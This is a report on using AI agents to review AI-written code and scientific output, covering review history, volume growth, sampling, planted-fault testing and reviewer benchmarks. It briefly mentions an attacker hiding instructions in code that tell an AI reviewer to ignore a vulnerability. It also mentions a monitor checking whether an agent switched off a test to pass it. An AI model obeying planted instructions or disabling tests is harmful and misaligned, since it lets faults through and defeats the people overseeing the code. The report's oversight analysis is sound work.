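# AI reviewing AI: when output exceeds what people can check

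## What review is, and what it means for one AI to review another

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before other people rely on it. Journals send manuscripts to referees, and software teams have colleagues read one another's code. Until a few years ago, people did both the writing and the reviewing. AI systems now write proofs, papers and, at some companies, much of the code, and developers have started to use them for review too. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that work in steps, using tools to do things like edit files and run programs, until they finish a task. This report calls whoever produces the work the writer and whoever examines it for faults the reviewer, and either can be a person or an agent.

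Most of the vocabulary comes from software, where programmers have had written procedures for review since the 1970s.

### One small change, made by people and then by agents

Suppose a sentence in a company's documentation wrongly implies that a certain access key will retrieve usage data, and a developer wants to correct it. The company keeps its code and documentation in a repository, a shared store of files that records every change. She makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged, rewrites the sentence there, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her change into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request's page holds the discussion, the history of the branch, the results of automated checks, and a "diff" that shows which lines she added and removed.

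The automated checks need attention only if they fail. They run the product's tests, build a trial version and perhaps scan for security holes. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. For a documentation fix, the checks can show little more than that the page still builds. A colleague then reads the diff and might notice that a second page has the same error. Each fault a reviewer reports is called a finding, and it is blocking if the team will not accept the change until someone resolves it. The developer corrects the second page, the checks run again and the colleague approves. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists the common conditions for merging as at least one approving review from another collaborator and a pass on every required check.

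In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a set of agents for handling pull requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes how AI did most of the work of correcting an error in the company's documentation. The page had confused a customer, and a product manager asked Claude Tag, an AI assistant, whether a fix was under way. Claude Tag opened a pull request with the correction. An automated reviewer called Code Review found nothing blocking, and a documentation reviewer signed off, though the article doesn't specify whether this was a person. An agent called Claude Approvals passed the change under the team's written policy, and the correction went in that evening.

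If a check had failed, another agent, PR Steward, could have repaired the failure. PR Steward also answers reviewers' comments and resolves conflicts with other people's changes, and after each new version it posts a note on what it did and how to undo it. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes these as tiny tasks that pull a writer away from other work, and reports that an agent now commonly does them on the team that builds Anthropic's coding tool.

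An AI reviewer's output looks much like a colleague's. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the possible problems they find against how the code behaves. Problems that pass this check appear as comments on particular lines, each with a severity. One sample finding, marked Important, points to line 142 of a file that handles logins, where renewing a user's access can collide with logging out and leave old sessions active. A "Nit" is a minor issue, and a "Pre-existing" finding is a bug that was there before the change.

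These findings neither approve nor block a change. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* still described approval as a human decision. Eight months later the company was offering an agent that could approve changes too. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that, with the right policy and automatic merging switched on, a change can reach the product without human involvement. By April the network company Cloudflare already had an internal system that approved clean changes and blocked seriously faulty ones, which it described in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). A team can also allow bot approval unintentionally. As Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns, GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the number that a repository requires, so a rule written with human reviewers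 in mind may let a change through on a bot's approval.

Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that in 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and merged it. That developer will often have written the agent's instructions too. This arrangement separates writer from reviewer less than traditional review does, even though a person reads the code.

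### What people have wanted from review

According to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, programmers from the 1940s to the 1960s looked at each other's work mainly when someone got stuck and asked for help. The first rigorous procedure came from IBM, where Fagan described an inspection by a team of about four in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). The team included the program's designer, the coder who implemented the design, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After the team heard an overview, each member studied the material alone. The team then met, and one member, usually the coder, paraphrased the material piece by piece while the others raised questions. Afterwards the author reworked the material and the moderator made sure every issue was resolved.

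Fagan defined an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or keeps a program from meeting its specification. He wanted the team to use the meeting only to find errors and not to work on solutions, because he thought a team works best with one objective at a time. He limited sessions to two hours because people got worse at finding errors after that. If the rework changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

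The results were good. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program found 82% of its errors, and in a case from systems programming they found about two thirds. Both percentages slightly overstate how well the method works. At Aetna, Fagan's total included only the errors found by inspection, testing and six months of use, so it left out any that nobody had yet run into.

Inspections also took a lot of time. Fagan allowed 90 to 100 person-hours for one in systems programming. According to Kamalı and colleagues, researchers found during the 1990s that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, which made the meeting hard to justify. Open-source projects reviewed code by email, which web tools later replaced. Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter practice at Microsoft in 2012, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17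 people as they reviewed, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from real reviews by subject.

Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing code for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code, for instance by making it more readable or removing unused parts, was the main reason for 39%. People also wanted to learn from one another's changes and to know what was happening to the product, and some managers wanted to make sure nobody could alter it in secret. But only 78 of the 570 review comments, or 14%, were about defects. Of those, 65 were about logic, mostly simple slips such as a wrong condition or an overlooked corner case, six were about high-level problems, and five were about security.

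A count of review comments doesn't show what share of the deep faults reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the changes contained. Bacchelli and Bird considered that the changes might have had few, but their interviews persuaded them otherwise. Programmers complained that colleagues criticized formatting and missed real mistakes, and admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs when the code was unfamiliar. The main difficulty was understanding the change. Of those surveyed, 91% needed longer for unfamiliar files, and 82% agreed that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, chiefly deeper and more detailed. So the human standard that people compare AI reviewers to is lower than the reputation of code review suggests, at least for design faults and for code the reviewer has not worked on.

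In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can do all code review and reduces its aims to four: finding defects, enforcing standards, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of its own codebase. The first two aims carry over directly when one agent reviews another's work. The last two require people to learn something, and they learn nothing from an exchange of comments between agents unless somebody reads it.

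### Scoring, monitoring and reviewing

People use the phrase "AI evaluating AI" for several activities. In one, a model acts as a judge: it gets a text and some criteria and returns a score, a label or a preference, sometimes with an explanation. For example, the developer of an agent that has to repair a fault in a login system might have it write two repairs and ask a second model which is better. Developers use judges to rank models because a judge is far cheaper than a panel of people. But a judge can prefer one repair even when both are broken.

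A second model could also monitor the agent's conduct by reading the record of its actions. For example, it could check whether the agent opened customer data it didn't need or switched off a test in order to pass it. An agent can behave properly throughout and still submit a faulty repair.

In review, the subject of this report, the reviewer examines the repair itself for problems and says what is wrong and where, specifically enough for a writer to act on, as with the collision at line 142. In practice, review overlaps with other kinds of checking. A reviewer that approves a change has given a verdict, as a judge does, and one that reports a deleted test has caught bad conduct after the fact.

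### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

People may want an AI reviewer for two different reasons. There may be more work than they can read, even though a person could judge any one item, or a single item may be too hard for a person to judge even with plenty of time. Research on "scalable oversight", which studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task, usually addresses the second problem. Anthropic gives the first reason for its approval agent. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as saying that people can easily keep up with approving every change when people write every line, but that its own team no longer works that way. Monperrus gives both reasons.

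Corrections like the documentation fix are hard to review only when there are too many of them. Anyone who knows the product can check in a few minutes whether an Admin key retrieves the data, but a hundred such corrections a day would overwhelm the person checking. Careful reading is slow even for a team. Fagan's teams of four inspected code at about 150 lines an hour, in at most two two-hour sessions a day, which comes to 600 lines a day. Today's reviewers work less formally and no doubt faster, but their speed does not increase just because the writer works faster.

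Difficulty alone can put a change beyond what people can check. A small project might receive one agent-written pull request in three months. The pull request alters the timing of logins and logouts, in files whose original author has left. The reviewers have enough time, but the change has a fault that shows only when two events happen in a particular order, and no one on the project knows the code well enough to think of that order. One of Bacchelli and Bird's respondents wrote that unfamiliar code takes much longer to review, "but even then understanding isn't very deep". Projects with this little agent-written work were typical in mid-2025, when the median repository in Raida and Hou's data opened one or two agent-written pull requests in the whole quarter. Volume can hardly have been the reason for wanting an AI reviewer at such a project.

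When a team needs an AI reviewer only because there is too much output for people to check, a reviewer about as good as a competent colleague is enough. The team can test whether it has one by having a person re-read a random sample of what the reviewer passed. When the output is too difficult for people to check, the reviewer has to find faults that they cannot, and re-reading a sample will not reveal its mistakes because the people re-reading it would miss the same faults. A high volume of output can also lead to this second problem. If reviewers do better in code they know, and agents write and review most of a codebase for a year, the team will know less and less of the code and find it harder to check.

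### Missed faults and false alarms

A reviewer can go wrong by failing to report a fault that is there, which is a missed fault, or by reporting one that is not, which is a false alarm. Invented counts make the relation between them easier to see. Let an agent review 1,000 changes, of which 200 contain a fault, and let it make at most one finding on each. (A finding on a faulty change might name the wrong fault, and would then be a false alarm and a missed fault at once. The table ignores this.)

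| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change has a fault | 150 | 50 missed faults | 200 |
| Change is sound | 80 false alarms | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 150 of the 200 faults, or 75%. Fagan called this percentage error detection efficiency, but researchers now mostly call it recall. The reviewer's precision, the percentage of its reports that are right, is 65% (150 of 230). Of the 770 changes it lets through, 50 are faulty, or about one in fifteen.

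Precision depends on the work as well as on the reviewer. Suppose the writers improve until only 20 changes in 1,000 have a fault, while the reviewer still catches three quarters of the faults and raises a false alarm on one sound change in ten. It now reports 15 real faults and 98 false alarms. Only 13% of its reports are right, and a developer who reads them all will probably soon stop reading them. This is one reason to be wary of any single accuracy figure for AI reviewers, including measured ones.

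People can identify a reviewer's false alarms by checking its comments. In an early experiment, Cloudflare engineers gave a language model a diff and asked it to find bugs. It made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Engineers could see that this was noise. A missed fault is harder to detect because it leaves no comment to check. Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Fagan estimated missed errors from the share that inspections usually find. If they usually find half, and this one found ten, then about ten remain. The estimate depends on the accuracy of that usual share, which has to come from earlier work whose remaining faults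 were found some other way.

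## Why volume is said to make AI reviewers necessary

Someone who thinks AI reviewers are worse than people can still conclude that software teams need them. The argument is about quantity, and it goes like this:

- The amount of work agents produce grows with the computing power a company buys.
- The time people have for reading does not.
- Releasing work that nobody has reviewed carries an unacceptable risk.
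- No cheaper remedy, such as producing less or reading only a sample, lowers the risk enough.
- So AI has to do the reviewing.

There is good evidence that output is growing faster than the time people have to read it, but much less evidence on how risky unread work is or how well remedies that take fewer resources work.

### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus makes the most uncompromising version of the case, arguing from published work without new data. He calls it a "dead end" to let agents write code and still require a person to review every change. His first reason is that developers with AI tools open more pull requests but people review no faster, so the queue grows until reviewers under time pressure approve changes with little scrutiny. His second, which would apply even to a team with time to spare, is that agents write plausible code whose errors are hard to see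 in a diff, so a person approves it because it looks right and the tests pass.

Monperrus also thinks human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and a change can wait more than a day for a response. The number of faults that a person would catch after an agent's review keeps shrinking. Monperrus doesn't estimate that number, so his conclusion is a judgment rather than a calculation. His evidence that people rubber-stamp agents' code is also weak, because he cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford about reviews at Microsoft, published long before agents wrote code.

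Even so, he would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. For everything else, which he thinks is the vast majority of changes, an agent's approval would be enough.

Monperrus answers five objections. An AI reviewer may miss a fault and approve the change without signaling doubt, so he would require several independent agents to agree, and train them to abstain when unsure. A reviewer built on the same model as the writer may share its blind spots, and for security he would use models that specialize in it. An attacker could hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewer to ignore a vulnerability, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defense against this. Another objection is that only a person can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. He replies that pull-request reviews rarely do this anyway, and that this judgment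 belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. He would also address ethical questions, such as a change's effect on users' privacy, before coding and after release.

His point about design fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding that review comments at Microsoft were rarely about high-level problems. His reliance on several agents is harder to assess, because it works only if they miss different faults and he gives no measurements of whether they do.

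### How fast output has grown

The best evidence on output comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and nobody from the company took part in the analysis. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

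Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of people reviewing them to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of all pull requests, down from 39%.

Output grew much less than computing power. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the company's main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Developers were still choosing and directing the work, which may have limited output. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case, because it did not limit developers' spending on AI.

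Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long the work in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the estimate for that person's output was more than 24 hours. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

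The figures that cover many companies come from firms with something to sell. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers on the company's own analytics platform to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16%, the average size of a pull request by 51%, and the median time a pull request spent in review by 441.5%. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the changes.

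Faros also found a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an agent. That is a relative rise, so a share of 10% would have become about 13%, not 41%. These figures can't all describe one typical team. Monthly incidents (failures in the running product) rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, which together would mean merges had fallen by more than half, yet merges per developer went up. Different companies probably supplied the data for different figures, since Faros reported any metric for which it had data from at least six companies. And because AI use rose over time, the comparison also reflects whatever else changed at these companies over the same two years.

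*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 38% said reviews had become slower, 25% said they had become faster.

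CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people believe they can't keep up. The answers are also impressions, and nearly a quarter of respondents said their organizations tracked no review metrics. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, a result that runs against CodeRabbit's interest. This suggests that volume has strained human review at most of these organizations but hasn't ended it. The reviews may not be thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail.

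The number of scientific papers has grown as well. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The Russian news site The Insider reported that submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years.

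Volunteer moderators check whether each paper meets arXiv's standards, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. These counts don't show how many of the papers were written by AI, or how many were bad. Moderation is much less demanding than review, because moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the server, not whether its results are right. If volume can overwhelm moderation, properly refereeing the same papers would be even less feasible.

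### When a team runs out of reading time

OpenAI has reported that a small team whose agents write all of its code opens 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, a team of ten would open 35 a day. If each review takes 45 minutes, the team needs about 26 hours of reviewing a day, a third of its 80 working hours. If output quadruples and each review still takes 45 minutes, the team needs 105 hours a day. Even if the engineers did nothing but review, the backlog would grow by 25 hours of work, or about 33 pull requests, every day.

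The answer depends heavily on the starting rate, and 3.5 pull requests a day is high. The developers in the study by He and colleagues opened about two per working day in April 2026. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), which covers 4,813 teams, rates a team "elite" if it merges more than 1.4 pull requests per developer per week.

| Pull requests per engineer | Review hours a day for ten engineers | At four times the output |
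|---|---|---|
| 1.4 a week (LinearB's threshold for "elite") | 2 | 8 |
| 2 a day (He and colleagues, April 2026) | 15 | 60 |
| 3.5 a day (assumed above) | 26 | 105 |

At LinearB's rate, a team that quadrupled its output would need about one person's working day for reviews. At two a day, it would need 60 of its ten engineers' 80 working hours, which is hard to imagine. People also can't read carefully for eight hours a day. Fagan's limit of four hours leaves the team 40 hours, so a team that starts at two a day would run out of review time once its output reached about 2.7 times the starting level.

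The 45-minute figure is a guess. At Fagan's inspection speed of 150 lines an hour, the 61-line median change at He's company would take 24 minutes, though a few very large changes would raise the average. If changes get bigger as well as more numerous, reading time grows faster than the table shows.

Delays become serious well before the hours run out. In the simplest model of a queue, a single reviewer takes pull requests in order. They arrive at random, and the time each one needs varies at random around a steady average. Utilization is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up. The average time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review is then

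time in the system = review time ÷ (1 − utilization)

At 80% utilization, a request takes five times the review time to complete, so a 45-minute review is finished 3.75 working hours after the request arrives. At 95% it takes 20 times the review time, or 15 hours, and as utilization approaches 100% the time grows without limit. The delays grow because work arrives in bunches. A reviewer with time to spare clears a bunch in the next quiet spell, but one with almost none is still working through it when the next bunch arrives.

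The formula overstates the delay for a team whose members can all review one another's changes, because a pull request then waits only when everyone is busy. Under the same assumptions, a pull request sent to ten reviewers who share a queue takes 1.2 times the review time at 80% utilization and 2.7 times at 95%. The delay still grows without limit as utilization approaches 100%. Most teams probably fall between the two cases, since often only one or two people know the files.

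This may partly explain why Faros found that time spent in review rose fivefold while merges rose only 16%. If a lone reviewer gets 19% more work and goes from being busy 80% of the time to 95%, the delay becomes four times as long. Faros mainly blames poorer code, which it thinks takes reviewers longer to bring up to standard. Larger changes would also slow review.

A queue rarely grows forever, because reviewers find ways to shorten it. At He's company, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. So a manager who watches only waiting times can miss much of the overload.

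### How risky unread work is

All this matters only if human review was preventing faults. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes and commented on fewer, yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may not have been catching much to begin with, or the extra faults may take longer to appear. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. He and colleagues also warn that counts of undone changes miss many defects and outages, so the counts rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in quality.

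Faros, by contrast, found 54% more bugs per developer and 29% more per pull request as AI use rose. It had not yet checked whether the pull requests' larger size explains these increases. Its data also provide little evidence about agents working alone, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. The average risk of unread work remains unclear, because the evidence consists of one independent study of a single company and a vendor's uneven data from many companies.

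An average would have limited use anyway, because the risk depends on what the software does. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can merge unread code and fix whatever breaks. In the older application, a bad change to how the database stores records could destroy data that undoing the change would not restore.

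A team can reduce its reading by sorting changes by risk. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. He would send changes to payment logic, access rules and database structure to an engineer who owns that area. But the sorting has to be correct, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer attention.

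### Producing less

Another remedy is to limit how many papers people can submit. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter at most two papers per calendar month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators spend time on them too. Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

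Submissions still rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). We can't tell from a single month how many papers would have arrived without the cap, and it could free up moderators' time for other authors even if the total keeps rising. But the cap is loose, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider notes. Five co-authors who take turns can still submit ten papers a month.

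Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, writing that the amount of science that enters the record now depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can get from a question to a result in days, and a person still chooses the questions. Her objection is strongest where the extra papers are worth having, but arXiv thinks many are not. It reports an increase in papers of narrow scope, studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text.

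A software company can slow production more easily than arXiv can, because it controls its own agents. It could tell them to open no more pull requests than the team can read, and it would lose only the value of the changes it gave up. That value is hard to know. He and colleagues found that developers were not padding their counts, but they acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes. The more the extra changes are worth, the more the company loses by limiting them, and the more reason it has to pay for some way of checking them.

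Faros recommends improving the code before anyone reviews it, by giving agents the team's standards and the intended design in advance, having them pass tests before they open a pull request, and limiting the size of each change. It argues that adding reviewers only treats the symptom. Smaller changes are easier to read, and better code does less harm if nobody reads it. But the number of changes stays the same or goes up, so this relieves the overload only if the code becomes good enough to leave some of it unread and the team has a way to check that it has.

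### Reading a random sample

People can estimate how many changes are faulty by reading a random sample. If a share *p* of all changes contains a fault, the probability that *n* randomly chosen changes are all free of faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 1% and 299 changes, this is just under 5%. So a reader who checks 299 random changes and finds no faults can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, a reader who finds no faults in *n* random changes can say with the same confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

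The formula does not include the total number of changes, so about 300 clean items are enough whether the agents produced three thousand changes or three million. The team with 140 pull requests a day opens 2,800 in a month of 20 working days. Reading them all at 45 minutes each would take 2,100 hours, but the ten engineers have 1,600. Reading 300 of them would take 225 hours.

Stricter limits require far more reading. To show that fewer than 1 change in 10,000 has a fault, reviewers must read about 30,000 changes and find no faults. That would take the whole team 14 months, with no time for anything else, and the agents would need almost 11 months to write that many changes. A company might want a limit this strict if a single fault could expose every customer's records, but it can't confirm that the limit is met by having people read the changes.

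The calculation also assumes that the reader finds no faults. If the reader finds one, the sample has to grow to about 475 to support the same claim. A reader of real code will often find several faults and have an estimate of the fault rate instead. For example, 15 faulty changes in 300 suggest a rate of 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The estimate applies only to the period the sample came from, so the reader has to take a new sample if the company switches to a new model.

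Sampling estimates the fault rate but removes only the faults in the sample. At a fault rate of 5%, the month's 2,800 changes include 140 faulty ones, and if the sample contains 15 of them, the team still releases the other 125. If the sample shows that unread changes are good enough, the team doesn't need an AI reviewer for them. If it shows that they aren't, and the team won't produce fewer changes, something has to examine every change. An AI reviewer could do that, but so could better tests, for the kinds of faults that tests can catch, so volume alone doesn't determine which to use.

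Readers must also recognize the faults in the changes they sample. If they notice only half of all faults, 300 apparently clean changes show that the rate is below 2%, not 1%. Monperrus's claim that people can't see the errors in agents' code would, if true, undermine sampling as much as it undermines full review. But people who read a sample have more time for each change. The team could spend two hours on each of its 300, running the code as well as reading it, and still use less than a third of the time needed to read everything.

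### Checking the AI reviewer with planted faults

An AI reviewer is one more thing for people to check, and it saves them no time if they have to reread everything it passes. They can instead read a random sample of what it passed, using the arithmetic above. Engineers can also plant faults by copying sound changes, putting one known fault in each copy, and mixing the copies into the reviewer's ordinary work, making sure nobody merges them.

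Say they plant 100 faults and the reviewer reports 80 of them. Its recall on planted faults is about 80%, or between 71% and 87% allowing for chance. The engineers know where they planted the faults, so they can measure this without rereading the changes. Suppose the reviewer also reports 40 faults that nobody planted, and people confirm that all 40 are real. If it catches natural faults as often as planted ones, those 40 are about 80% of the natural faults, so there were about 50 and it missed about ten. This estimate is based on a measurement of the team's current reviewer, unlike Fagan's estimate of missed errors.

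Planting faults to test an AI reviewer doesn't take more work as output grows. A team that goes from 35 pull requests a day to 140 can keep planting the same 100 faults, although people will have more of the reviewer's reports to confirm. A team can also test whether its human reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code by planting faults in some of it and counting how many they approve.

The estimate goes wrong if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose the reviewer catches only 40% of natural faults. Its 40 confirmed reports then mean that there were 100 natural faults and it missed 60, but the test still puts its catch rate at 80%. Faults that are easy to find are also the easiest to plant. Reversing a condition is simple, but inventing a design that fails only when two events happen in an unusual order takes knowledge and effort. Engineers can plant more realistic faults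 by undoing old bug fixes, but this only brings back the kinds of bugs that somebody once managed to find.

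## How well AI reviewers find faults

A team can measure an AI reviewer's recall, the share of real faults it finds, only if it has a list of known faults. To measure precision, the share of findings that are real, someone competent has to check each finding. Companies often publish the share of findings that developers act on instead, because they can count it from their own records without judging whether each finding is real.

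A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One that comments only when almost certain can have high precision and still find very little, while one that lists every conceivable problem catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The share of findings that developers act on can also be higher or lower than the share that are right, because developers sometimes make a needless edit when it is quicker than arguing, and sometimes leave a real fault alone because it is too minor to fix.

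### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and a reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones, so only 40 of the 135 flagged changes, or 30%, are really faulty. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a flagged change is faulty = odds before review × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

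Before review, the odds that a change is faulty are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by eight, giving 8 to 19, or a 30% chance that the change is faulty. Raising the detection rate to 90% halves the number of missed faults but increases that chance only to 32%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead increases it to 46%, but ten faulty changes still get through.

OpenAI put precision first when it trained the reviewer in Codex, and accepted somewhat lower recall. Developers bypass a noisy tool, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximize

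P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being real, as in the example, and takes ten minutes to check, with another ten wasted if it is a false alarm. Reporting it is then worthwhile only if catching a real fault saves nearly an hour. A bug that destroys data easily meets that standard, but a spelling mistake in someone's private notes doesn't.

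Benchmarks that treat a project's official fix as faultless can also count true findings as false alarms, which makes a reviewer's measured precision too low. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches, which are small changes meant to fix a reported problem. The models rejected 27 patches that the benchmark counted as correct. In 18 cases the model named a real defect that the official fix shared, and in five it named a real defect outside the task. Only one rejection described a defect that doesn't occur. The coders who sorted the findings often disagreed at first about what lay outside the task, so the count of five is uncertain.

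### The Code Review Agent Benchmark

The best-documented test of review agents, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), takes its reference faults from people's comments on real pull requests. The researchers began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and used a language model to remove questions, praise and anything else a test couldn't verify. For each of the 595 remaining comments, a model tried to write a test that failed on the submitted code and passed after the pull request's author addressed the comment. The researchers then gave each comment, without its test, to a coding agent, and kept the comment only if the agent could use it to make the test pass. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

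To be scored, a reviewer comments on each pull request. The same coding agent revises the code by following those comments, and the tests then run on the revised code. If a test now passes, the reviewer gets credit for finding the fault. This method avoids comparing the wording of comments, which can mislead. In one case, a person and Codex both pointed out that a function read the contents of its input before checking the input's shape, yet a standard measure of word overlap gave the two comments a score of zero.

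The study evaluated Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the commercial agent Devin and the open-source PR-Agent. The tests include 42 behavioral ones, which run the code and check what it does. The other 192 are structural and inspect the text of the code for an expected change.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioral tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
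| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together the four agents passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. People score 100% only because the benchmark consists of their comments, and it doesn't measure how many of those comments a second person would have made.

Some misses are disagreements about the fix. Claude Code noticed that a database field limited to 200 characters might be too short, and suggested a longer limit. The human reviewer had asked for a type of field with no such limit, and the test looked for that type, so Claude Code failed. Structural tests like this one account for most of Claude Code's lead. On the behavioral tests, Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments, although 42 tests are too few to rank the agents reliably.

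Two of the researchers also read 92 of the agents' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. The sample is small, but it suggests an agent can miss most of the issues people raised and still make mostly valid comments.

Other benchmarks start from faults that were discovered later. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses bugs that people eventually fixed, including some that the original reviewers had missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) takes defects from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, and traces each to the pull request that introduced it. It tests eight review agents built on four models, plus Google's Gemini Code Assist, on 584 cases. Language models judged whether a comment identified the defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

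Claude Code scored about a third on the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but the defects here had reached the product, so whatever human review the changes received had failed to stop them. An agent that finds a third of these defects adds something to human review, even if it misses most of what people find. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same unseen changes and count what each finds, which neither benchmark does.

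### Reviewing instructions for agents

Many repositories contain instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell agents in ordinary prose which commands to run and which conventions to follow. No compiler or test can check whether an instruction is true or necessary, so a mistake gets through unless a reviewer notices it. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 2,870 pull requests that changed such files, from 2,246 popular repositories. In 72% of the pull requests, nobody made a comment evaluating the change to the instructions.

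They sorted the reviewers' comments into 16 kinds of concern without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each comment. The table shows eight of the 16.

| Concern | Share of people's comments | Share of AI reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A fact about the project is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The text is obvious or useless | 5.6% | 0.4% |
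| The rule or file should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The text is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| A command or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

One person pointed out that a file described a directory the project didn't have. Another thought a passage did nothing useful because it only listed the software the project depended on.

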